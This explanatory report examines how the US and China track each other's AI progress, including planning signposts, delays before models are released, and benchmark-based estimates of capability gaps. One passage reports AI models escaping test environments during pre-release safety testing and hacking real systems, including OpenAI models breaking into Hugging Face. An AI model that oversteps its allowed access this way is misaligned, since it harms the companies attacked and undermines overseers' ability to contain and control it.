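# Signposts of rival national AI programs: how late they appear and how they can be hidden

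## What is a signpost, and where does delay enter?

A signpost is an observable fact that planners track to learn whether an assumption behind their strategy still holds. The idea comes from military and corporate planning. It applies to artificial intelligence (AI) because the United States and China each treat the other's progress as a question of national security, and neither tells the other how far it has come. Each government therefore has to infer the state of the rival program from signs. Officials may also tie plans to those signs, such as tightening export controls if the rival's models catch up. Such a plan works only if the sign appears early enough and somebody recognizes it.

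Observers rely mostly on five signs. They look at the models that companies release and at how those models score on benchmarks, which are standardized tests for AI systems. They also track AI chips leaving factories and crossing borders, the construction of data centers, and researchers, including where they work, what they publish, and whether they stop publishing. Some of these signs are leading indicators, which appear before the capability they point to. For example, a company has to build a data center before it can train a model there. Benchmark scores come later because a model has to exist before anyone can test it.

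### The planning method

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND, a nonprofit research institute, developed for a US Army exercise that looked up to thirty years ahead. The Army's planners had been extending current trends into a likely future world, which is reasonable in stable times, but the end of the Cold War left few stable trends to extend. The RAND team instead started from the existing plan and looked for the assumptions it depended on.

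The method has five steps. Planners list the plan's important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force a significant change of plan. They identify which of these could plausibly fail within the period of the plan, and define signposts for them. Then they choose shaping actions, which try to keep an assumption from failing (or to make it fail, if that would be welcome), and hedging actions, which prepare the organization for a failure it cannot prevent. Dewar, in a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the method with a dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes warm weather, and a forecast of rain that morning is the signpost. Phoning ahead for a table is a shaping action. Asking the neighbor today whether you could borrow his car on Friday, in case yours breaks down, is a hedging action.

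Strategies for AI rest on assumptions of the same kind, often unstated. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, point to several: whether progress will accelerate toward superintelligence or stay uneven, whether a breakthrough is easy or hard for others to replicate, and whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on wide use. Suppose Washington's strategy assumes that replication is hard. A natural signpost would be the capability gap, which is how many months after the leader a follower reaches the same measured performance. A shrinking gap would cast doubt on the assumption.

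Dewar and colleagues define a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". Good signposts are hard to find, mostly because the indication has to be clear. The sign must be genuine, since an opponent may send false messages, and it must be unambiguous, which they expect to be the harder condition. In one future they imagine, the United Nations replaces the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would not establish that, nor would three in the next four conflicts, so someone has to judge how many would be enough. They found signposts easier to identify for weapons technology, where demonstrations and deployments are visible and the interval between them is fairly well known. Even so, they note that the anti-tank weapons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War came as a surprise.

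A signpost can be a very small event. The RAND team takes an example from Peter Schwartz's book on scenario planning. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell worried that a reforming Soviet Union might flood Europe with cheap gas, so they listed the politicians and economists who might lead such a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser, and anyone with Shell's list could read the appointment as a sign that reform was coming.

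The second strand of the method comes from Dutch water management. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, combined an approach rooted in the RAND work with maps of possible sequences of action, drawn like a metro map. Each line is a policy that runs until its "adaptation tipping point", where it no longer meets its objectives and the planner has to change to another line. In an illustrative case for the Rhine delta, they estimated that the current water policy would suffice for about thirty years. Their plan also contains triggers, which are the signpost levels at which a planned change of policy begins. After the first measures are in place, planners hold the remaining ones until a trigger event occurs.

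Whether the plan works depends on timing. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018) note that any measure needs lead time, because people have to study, prepare and build it. They count back from the tipping point to find the latest moment a government can decide in time, and the signal should arrive before then. Dewar and colleagues had already turned the same idea into a decision rule. The planner can wait if warning will come early enough for the measure to work, but should consider acting now if it will come too late. If no warning will come, waiting is safe only when the measure can still work after the assumption has visibly failed.

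The Dutch work also found that signs close to the cause of a change tend to appear earlier and with less noise than signs of its consequences. Global sea level, for instance, gives a clearer early signal than measurements along the Dutch coast. However, officials find signs of consequences, such as flood damage, more convincing. In AI, chips and data centers would be signs near the cause, and benchmark results would be signs of the consequence. The analogy is limited because rival states may try to hide these signs, which is not a problem with sea level.

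### What observers of AI count

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the software that uses them. During training, computers process enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve the model's outputs. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download and run them. Others sell access and keep the weights private. A developer may also have an internal model, which it can use but has not released.

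Training consists mostly of vast amounts of simple arithmetic, and AI chips are processors that perform many of these calculations at once. The best-known is the H100 from the American company Nvidia, which performs roughly a thousand trillion operations per second in a number format common in training. Because data centers hold many kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), so a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half a unit. The conversion is rough because it usually leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect how well thousands of them work on one model.

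Computing capacity attracts so much attention for two reasons. First, it has mattered for results. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (JPMorganChase, 2026) reports that better hardware has tended to go with stronger models, and that running a model for millions of users can take more computing than training it did. Second, capacity is easier to observe than algorithms, because a large computing cluster needs chips from a handful of manufacturers, a building and a great deal of electricity, while an idea for a better algorithm fits in one person's head. Yet capacity is an ambiguous sign. JPMorganChase puts installed data-center capacity at 53.7 gigawatts in the United States and 31.9 in China, but also cites estimates that up to 80 percent of China's data centers may be idle. An observer who counted only buildings and power lines would badly overestimate how much computing was being done.

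The same bank's report is an example of a published set of indicators. It follows US-China competition in AI along seven dimensions (policy, hardware, models and software, finance, socioeconomics, energy, and the military and security field), with short watchlists of developments. Under hardware, the bank watches whether the United States tightens or relaxes its export controls, and whether Chinese chipmakers can expand advanced production without the most advanced lithography machines, which they cannot buy. These are sensible signposts, but they have no triggers, because the watchlist does not specify how many chips a year would count as success or what anyone should do in response.

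Work aimed at governments has the same gap. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, urges US policymakers to track both the inputs to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks) and key performance thresholds. The thresholds would be a step toward triggers. But the report also warns that AGI's arrival may be neither discrete nor observable, in which case there would be no date on which a trigger could fire.

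### From event to effect

When something happens in a rival's program, such as a laboratory finishing training a model, five more things must happen before the other government can counter it. The event must leave a trace, such as a paper, a purchase or a rumor. Someone must collect the trace, and someone must recognize what it means. The government must then decide on a response, and the response must take effect.

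Two quantities summarize the chain. The observation lag is the time from the event to the moment the other government recognizes it. The response time is the time from recognition to the moment a countermeasure takes effect, and it covers both deciding and carrying out. In symbols, with *t* for the date of each step:

observation lag = *t*(recognition) − *t*(event)

response time = *t*(effect) − *t*(recognition)

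The sum of the two delays is the period in which the rival's advance goes unanswered. A government can shorten it by watching better or by preparing its measures in advance. Collecting information does not by itself end the observation lag, because a report nobody has read leaves the government as ignorant as before.

The two countries probably differ a good deal in how well they collect information. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) write in *China's Advanced AI Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that China has run a network for gathering open scientific and technical information since 1958. The network focuses mainly on the United States and, by their account, employs about a hundred thousand people. They found no comparable open-source system in any liberal democracy, but they were arguing for creating one, so their figures deserve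 some caution. They also describe the network less as an early-warning system than as a way to find technology worth acquiring, so China may collect well and still be slow to recognize a strategic change.

### Late, hidden, misread

The chain can fail in three ways. A signal is late when every link works but the news arrives too late to be useful for a decision. A signal is hidden when the rival practices concealment, deliberately delaying, removing or falsifying evidence of its progress. A signal is misread when it is visible but observers overlook it, explain it away or read too much into it.

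Lateness, concealment and misreading call for different remedies. A planner can address lateness by looking for signs closer to the cause or by preparing a faster response. More and different sources may help against concealment, especially sources the rival does not control. More collection does little for a government that misreads what it already has. While waiting, a planner cannot tell whether a sign is late, hidden or absent because the rival has made no progress, since there is nothing to see in any of these cases.

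Hannas and colleagues describe how they overlooked signs of AI work in Wuhan, none of which were secret. They had followed AI for years and had listed possible indicators of Chinese progress, including new buildings, concentrations of computing resources and the "disappearance" of significant researchers. When they counted Chinese AI papers in 2021, they were surprised to find a school at Wuhan University in second place for 2020. It had been first in 2015, and two other Wuhan institutions were also in the top twenty. They had earlier noticed a research grant of more than $10 million to a professor in the city, in a field where the average was near $118,000, but had dismissed it as an outlier. They also missed the opening of a large AI computing center there in May 2021.

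Their hindsight also needs a second look, because the Chinese company that startled Washington less than three years after their study appeared was DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, not Wuhan. DeepSeek published its progress as it went. In February 2024 it posted a paper on mathematical reasoning that included the training technique it would later use for its R1 model. In May 2024 it released V2, an open-weight model so cheap to run that Chinese competitors cut their prices. On November 20 it opened a preview of a reasoning model that scored close to OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. On December 26 it released V3. According to the accompanying technical report, the final training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips (about 2,000 H100e) and cost about $5.6 million. R1 followed on January 20, 2025. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing nearly $600 billion of market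 value, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call the same day. In mid-April Nvidia disclosed that Washington now required a license for exports to China of the H20, a chip designed to stay within earlier limits.

The observation lag was a week counting from R1, about a month from V3, and more than eight months from V2. These figures are upper bounds for the government, since some officials may well have understood the papers before the president spoke. The H20 restriction came about eleven weeks after January 27, but a rule on new exports could not affect chips already in China, and the administration agreed to let sales resume that July.

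JPMorganChase describes R1 as the event that revealed how much of the competition had been out of view. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an American Affairs essay on Chinese industrial policy, argues that American observers had underrated China despite the available evidence, and the dates fit this account better. Both accounts blame much the same belief, that Chinese companies can copy but not innovate. That belief was itself an assumption that needed a signpost, and it gave people who held it a reason to discount V2 and V3 when they appeared.

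Then many of the same observers overcorrected. According to American Affairs, DeepSeek's technical advances have been overstated. The famous $5.6 million figure, for example, covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had explained this in its own report, published a month before the market fell.

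## How long can an AI model exist before outsiders know of it?

Unlike DeepSeek, some developers say nothing about a finished model for weeks or months. The length of this delay depends partly on when one starts counting, because a model is built in stages. During pretraining, the long first stage, it learns from a huge amount of text. Post-training then shapes its behavior, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions or reason through a problem before answering. Employees may start using the model before this work is complete. Selected outsiders may get it next, and the public last. A rival government's observation lag can end at any of these points, or between them if someone leaks the information.

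Nearly all the dated cases are American. One date in this table is an inference, and developers or published reports document the rest.

| Model (developer) | Existed by | Public knew by | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | July 2025, completion date unknown | July 2025 | months away when announced |
| First Mythos model (Anthropic) | February 24, 2026 | April 2026 at the latest | June 9, 2026, as the related Fable 5 |
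| Mathematics model (OpenAI) | September 18, 2026 (inferred) | October 6, 2026 | still unreleased on October 7, 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October 28, 2026, completion date unknown | October 28, 2026 | November 10, 2026 |

### From training to release

GPT-4 is the usual example. OpenAI states in its system card, the safety document released with the model, that training finished in August 2022, about seven months before the public release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation that an AI model drafted and a person spot-checked, quotes the same card as saying that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test the model that same month. So a few people outside the company knew of GPT-4 early on. Members of the public were also using it through Microsoft's Bing chatbot for the last five weeks before the release, but Microsoft confirmed this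 only on release day.

Outsiders have to infer most later intervals. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, and it is unclear which one he meant or which stage of training he was counting. Even with the developer's own statement, the gap between training and release could have been anything from two to nine months.

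There is even less evidence about OpenAI's olympiad model. In July 2025 the company announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that GPT-5 came out that August, while the stronger mathematical model was to stay unreleased for months. The model existed by the time of the contest, but when OpenAI finished it is not public.

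Anthropic's Mythos models, which are Claude models unusually good at finding software flaws, had the best-documented staged release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 blog post, dates their first internal use to February 24. About 150 organizations got a preview in April, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026), and Reuters' *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) mentions the US government among those with early access. On June 9 Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. Outsiders therefore knew of Mythos within about nine weeks of its first internal use, and the public could use a model of its class after fifteen weeks.

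Amodei put the wait at about four months when he defended Anthropic's record in October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*. He was answering a critic who accused the company of simply wanting to win the race, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice, but the other dates are close to his figure. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 published the February and June dates within a day in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), so readers in Beijing got this disclosure about as fast as readers in Washington, eight months after the event.

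For hacking, one of the capabilities that governments worry about most, the lag continued after the June release. Anthropic explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that requests to Fable 5 on some topics go to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to prevent misuse in areas like cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of those safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got it. A foreign analyst who tested Fable 5's hacking ability that month may therefore have been partly measuring Opus 4.8.

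Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a public test score before its general release. On October 28, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked it first on the testing company's main index. Google was then offering it only to selected users, who were cyber defenders according to *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking* (Levytam, 2026). Thirteen days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its release to developers, businesses and consumers. The model existed for more than those thirteen days before general release, because Google must have finished it some time before anyone could test it.

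The access companies give outside evaluators sets similar minimums. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, first received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. The UK government's testers had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The company decides when to let testers in, so this short access doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had existed for only a few days.

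### Why developers hold models back

Developers mostly cite safety as their reason for holding models back. They want time to test a model for dangerous abilities and to build misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block harmful requests. In November 2026 Amodei disclosed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers were not yet good enough. Johnson (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

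The same essay describes another delay that is easy to confuse with these. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Johnson reported this as a delay to a model's release, but the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* is about pretraining. A rival government would want to know which was delayed, because a company that has only paused release may already be using a stronger model internally, while one that has not started pretraining does not have the new model yet.

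Outsiders also can't easily check such an announcement. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway. Research also continues during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He expects more from another of Amodei's measures, an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. He estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up as AI takes over more of the research. A rival would be badly mistaken to treat either announcement as a halt.

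Governments also cause delays. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists US export controls on Claude Fable and restrictions on the release of GPT-5.6. Outsiders can at least see these restrictions, which show that a model worth restricting exists.

Commercial reasons are plausible too, although companies have less to gain from advertising them. A company that had both safety and commercial reasons could truthfully announce only the first. Because a large model is so costly to run for the public, a developer may prefer to wait for a cheaper version. It may also want to keep a strong model to itself so that its own researchers can use it to build the next one and competitors cannot train their models on its answers, a technique called distillation. *Beware delaying public deployment* generally favors early release but concedes that helping other developers is plausibly its biggest drawback.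 METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, adds that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft.

### How unreleased models come to light

Developers often reveal an unreleased model themselves because they want credit for what it can do, as with the olympiad result. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, all from an internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) links to a manuscript whose folder name contains the date September 18. If that is the date of the draft, the model had probably existed for at least eighteen days when OpenAI posted the manuscripts. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) confirms that OpenAI had not released the model by then. Anthropic also revealed an unreleased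 research version of Claude, which one of the company's mathematicians used to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

A rival can learn a lot about a model's mathematical ability from results like these, but much less about its size, cost or other skills. The developer also picks the problems and the date. If it preferred secrecy, it could stay out of the contest and not publish the papers.

An accident can reveal a model before its developer announces it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety tests before release. Over the summer of 2026, according to Johnson, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and others also escaped from test environments, and some of them hacked real systems. Such an incident shows outsiders that a model exists and some of what it can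 do. It is a poor basis for planning, though, because there may be no incident, and the victim may not realize that an AI model was responsible until the developer admits it.

Outsiders can also learn of an unreleased model from people who know about it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described debates inside and around the two companies and said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. With that many sources, the existence of such models is hard to doubt. But "far more powerful" is difficult to convert into a capability gap in months, and the sources had their own views on whether the companies should release the models or even continue training new ones.

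Staged access increases the number of people who can reveal that a model exists. Once 150 organizations have a preview, the model's existence is no longer secret, although its most sensitive abilities may still be. A rival could know by April that Mythos existed but could not run its own tests on a model of that class before June.

### What is known about Chinese models

The public record for China consists mainly of model releases. DeepSeek went more than seven months between V2 and V3, then released R1 25 days after V3. By October 2026 it had added V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash, which appear in hardware tests by Artificial Analysis (2026). lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026) reproduces a ranking dated May 31, 2026 that includes Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max. Kimi K3 was out by July, and Artificial Analysis was comparing Carbon with Kimi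 K3.1 Pro in late October, so Moonshot had two new versions in five months. Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 sometime between April and July.

Most of these dates show only that a model was already out by then. More importantly, the time between releases doesn't show how long a company held each model before releasing it. A company that releases a model every three months might hold each one for two weeks or for half a year.

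DeepSeek stated in its technical report on V3 that it had used a model from its R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. Some version of R1 was therefore in internal use at least 25 days before R1's release, though it was at most a partial secret after the November preview.

Delays are harder to interpret. Press reports in August 2025 attributed the late arrival of R2, DeepSeek's planned successor to R1, to failed attempts to train it on Huawei chips. If those reports are right, DeepSeek was having trouble making the model, but outsiders would have seen the same delay if it had been holding back a finished one.

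There is no public evidence that any Chinese developer has a finished model well ahead of its released ones, and no dated case comparable to Mythos. This lack of evidence is only a weak sign that no such model exists, because most of what the public knows about hidden American models comes from disclosures like Amodei's essays or from employees talking to reporters, and Chinese companies have no equivalent of those essays.

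China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence public opinion. They exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so an internal model need not appear in the registry. According to *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, the government does not seem to check new models for dangerous cyber or biological capabilities. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both powerful open-weight models, were released without any visible scrutiny. But developers regularly talk to regulators informally, and *China's Mythos Moment* predicts that they will seek approval this way before releasing anything alarming. Informal approval would leave little evidence for foreign observers to find.

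Two changes could make China's progress harder for outsiders to track. Some Chinese companies have begun to keep the weights of their best models private to earn money, and ChinaTalk gives Alibaba's Qwen as an example. Outsiders can still test a closed model if the company sells access, but they cannot examine its weights. ChinaTalk also cites a July 7 news report that regulators were considering barring the most advanced models from public release or restricting them to domestic use. A few days later, Xi Jinping praised openness in a speech at a conference in Shanghai but also called for AI to remain under human control, so the speech is consistent with either keeping models open or restricting them.

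Zhipu's co-founder said a Chinese company would build a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026. Four ChinaTalk writers estimated how likely Beijing would be to release such a model, stage access to it or keep it secret. Three thought secrecy, with the model confined to laboratories and ministries, was the least likely outcome, at 10 to 20 percent. They thought a normal release, or staged access starting with ministries and large companies, was more likely. The fourth ranked secrecy first, at 45 percent, citing China's history of classified strategic projects. These are guesses by informed people who share an office and read the same news, and I think the size of their disagreement is the useful result.

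### Whether the hidden gap leaves governments uninformed

Acharya and Delaney argue that the most advanced AI models are now kept out of public view while policymakers debate chatbots and deepfakes. They say these internal models are the first to acquire dangerous skills and increasingly help to build their successors, and that officials and outside auditors cannot see the risks. METR similarly argued in 2025 that testing a powerful model just before release is too late, because the model can cause harm through theft or internal misuse before then.

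*Beware delaying public deployment* objects to the delay itself. If a company withholds a model from the public but lets its own researchers use it, the company's internal capabilities advance while everyone else reacts to older ones. The post recommends delaying release only if development and internal use slow down too. Its author admits that early release could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and is far from certain of the conclusion. The author also thinks that sharing a model with selected partners, as a compromise, forgoes most of the benefits of public release.

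That compromise helps some governments more than others. The US government had access to Mythos before the public did, and its testers had a week with Claude Opus 4.6. The Chinese government had to rely on announcements, leaks and whatever its intelligence services could obtain. There is no public sign that the US government has comparable access to models inside Chinese companies.

There is good evidence that competition keeps the gap short. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company holds back a model for long, a competitor may release a better one. Google released Gemini 4 Neon eight days after Carbon's general release, and Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that the company "continues to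 accelerate its release cadence". Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model, when they used to get weeks.

Yet Anthropic announced its pause less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when the pressure to sell was presumably high. Some of Mills's sources also think a company could keep a model internal and earn money by selling products built on it. And a constant release delay can hide a growing gap in capability between internal and public models. If progress doubles in speed, a four-month delay creates as large a gap as an eight-month delay would have before.

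Unknown delays also distort comparisons between the two countries. Suppose an American company releases a model four months after finishing it, and a Chinese company releases an equally strong model six months after that release. The Chinese company finished nine months after the American one if it held its model for one month, but only four months after if it held it for six. Outsiders see the same release dates either way, and for Chinese models they don't know which delay to assume.

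## How well do benchmark results show how far behind a rival is?

Analysts measure a capability gap in months by taking the follower's newest model, finding when the leading country first released a model that scored as well on the same tests, and counting the months between the two releases. If a Chinese model comes out in June and an American model with the same score came out the previous December, the gap is six months. Estimates published in 2026 for China's best models still range from under two months to eight months.

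### From a score to a number of months

The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, and it can be much longer. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that China's best model was about five months behind looking backward, but that Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, eleven months after its launch.

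A single test covers too little, so evaluators combine many. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the research group Epoch AI both borrow item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. In CAISI's version each model has a capability level θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

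*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(δ − θ))

A model whose capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has an even chance of solving it. The evaluators fit θ and δ to all the results at once. Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), adds a number for how sharply each benchmark separates models of similar ability.

On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) estimated scores of 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and CAISI put the gap at about eight months.

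A rival's model rarely matches an earlier model's score exactly, so the comparison usually gives a range. From preliminary results, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fell between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro on the ECI. OpenAI had released those models on February 5 and March 5, 2026, and K3 came out on July 16, so by that estimate it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. Drawing a trend line through each country's best models and measuring the gap in time between the lines gave 6.1 months. Trend lines depend less on when individual models happen to be released, but they hide sudden jumps.

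K3's score was uncertain, with a 90 percent interval 4.3 points wide. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval equals nearly four months of progress.

### The current estimates

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. CAISI's next full report was *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI has published one series of estimates for Chinese models and another for open-weight models. It also built a separate cyber index, which Barry applied to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka made his own calculation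 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Source | Date | Follower | Basis | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | data into December 2025 | Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 benchmarks in five fields | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | open-weight models since January 2026 | ECI | 4 on average |
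| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 15 benchmarks in four fields | about 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | hacking tests only | about 4 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | hacking tests only | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis scores | about 3 |

Part of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different periods and different models. Epoch AI's average lag of seven months goes back to 2023 and includes a time when Chinese models were 14 months behind, while its estimate of four months covers only early 2026. The four-month estimate also applies to open-weight models from any country, although the strongest of these have been Chinese.

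The estimated gap depends on which tests are used. scaling01 found K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI in the same month. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 thinks it measures everyday usefulness more than general ability. Raschka's estimate of three months also relies on Artificial Analysis's scores, so it probably belongs at the low end for the same reason. A government that had planned to act when the gap fell below three months would have done so in July 2026 if it used the Artificial Analysis index, but not if it used the ECI.

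The hacking estimates are even harder to reconcile. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and Epoch AI's estimated lag of six or seven months puts it at January or February too, about where CAISI had placed the older model. Yet Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI's and Epoch AI's tests evidently don't measure quite the same thing.

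After a jump at the frontier, a follower can also fall further behind in months even as each of its new models improves on the last, until it matches that jump. UK AISI writes that two models in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest gains in hacking ability it had seen.

A gap in points also doesn't convert neatly into months. Epoch AI reports its gap as both four months and 8 ECI points, but at 14 points a year the frontier would take almost seven months to gain 8 points. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make a similar gain, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

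### What withheld releases do to the estimate

All these estimates count from public releases. Suppose the follower finishes a model and holds it for *a* months before releasing it, and the leader held its equally capable model for *b* months. Then

public gap = *t*(follower's release) − *t*(leader's release)

true gap = [*t*(follower's release) − *a*] − [*t*(leader's release) − *b*] = public gap − *a* + *b*

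If the public gap is six months, and the follower held its model back for one month and the leader for five, the true gap is 6 − 1 + 5 = 10 months. If the delays are swapped, it is 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 months. Equal delays cancel, however long they are. An observer who knows only that each delay was between one and five months can place the true gap only between two and ten months, a wider range than the spread of estimates in the table.

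The delay *b* is for the older model that the follower has just matched, and the delay for the leader's current best model may be quite different. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos did not affect K3's backward-looking gap, because K3 did not come close to Mythos. The decision will affect the gap once a Chinese model matches Mythos. If this happens in March 2027, as scaling01's trend line suggests, the gap will be eleven months measured from the launch of Mythos Preview, but more than twelve measured from its first known internal use.

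The formula also assumes a model is finished when the delay begins. If the developer keeps improving the model during those months, the final version did not exist at the start, so subtracting the whole delay overcorrects.

### Leaked questions, chosen tests and crowded scores

Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. CAISI's results for V4 Pro show a similar pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs in real software, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 79 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44 and 60 percent. Leaked questions would explain the wider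 gap on private tests, but so would private tests being harder or covering different skills.

Developers also choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as strong as American models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI estimated a gap of eight months. Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark that Moonshot left out, K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

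CAISI has an interest in the outcome, since part of its job is to advance American leadership in AI. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on one test to check that it was running the model properly. But it chose the tests, and a set with more weight on mathematics would have made China's gap smaller.

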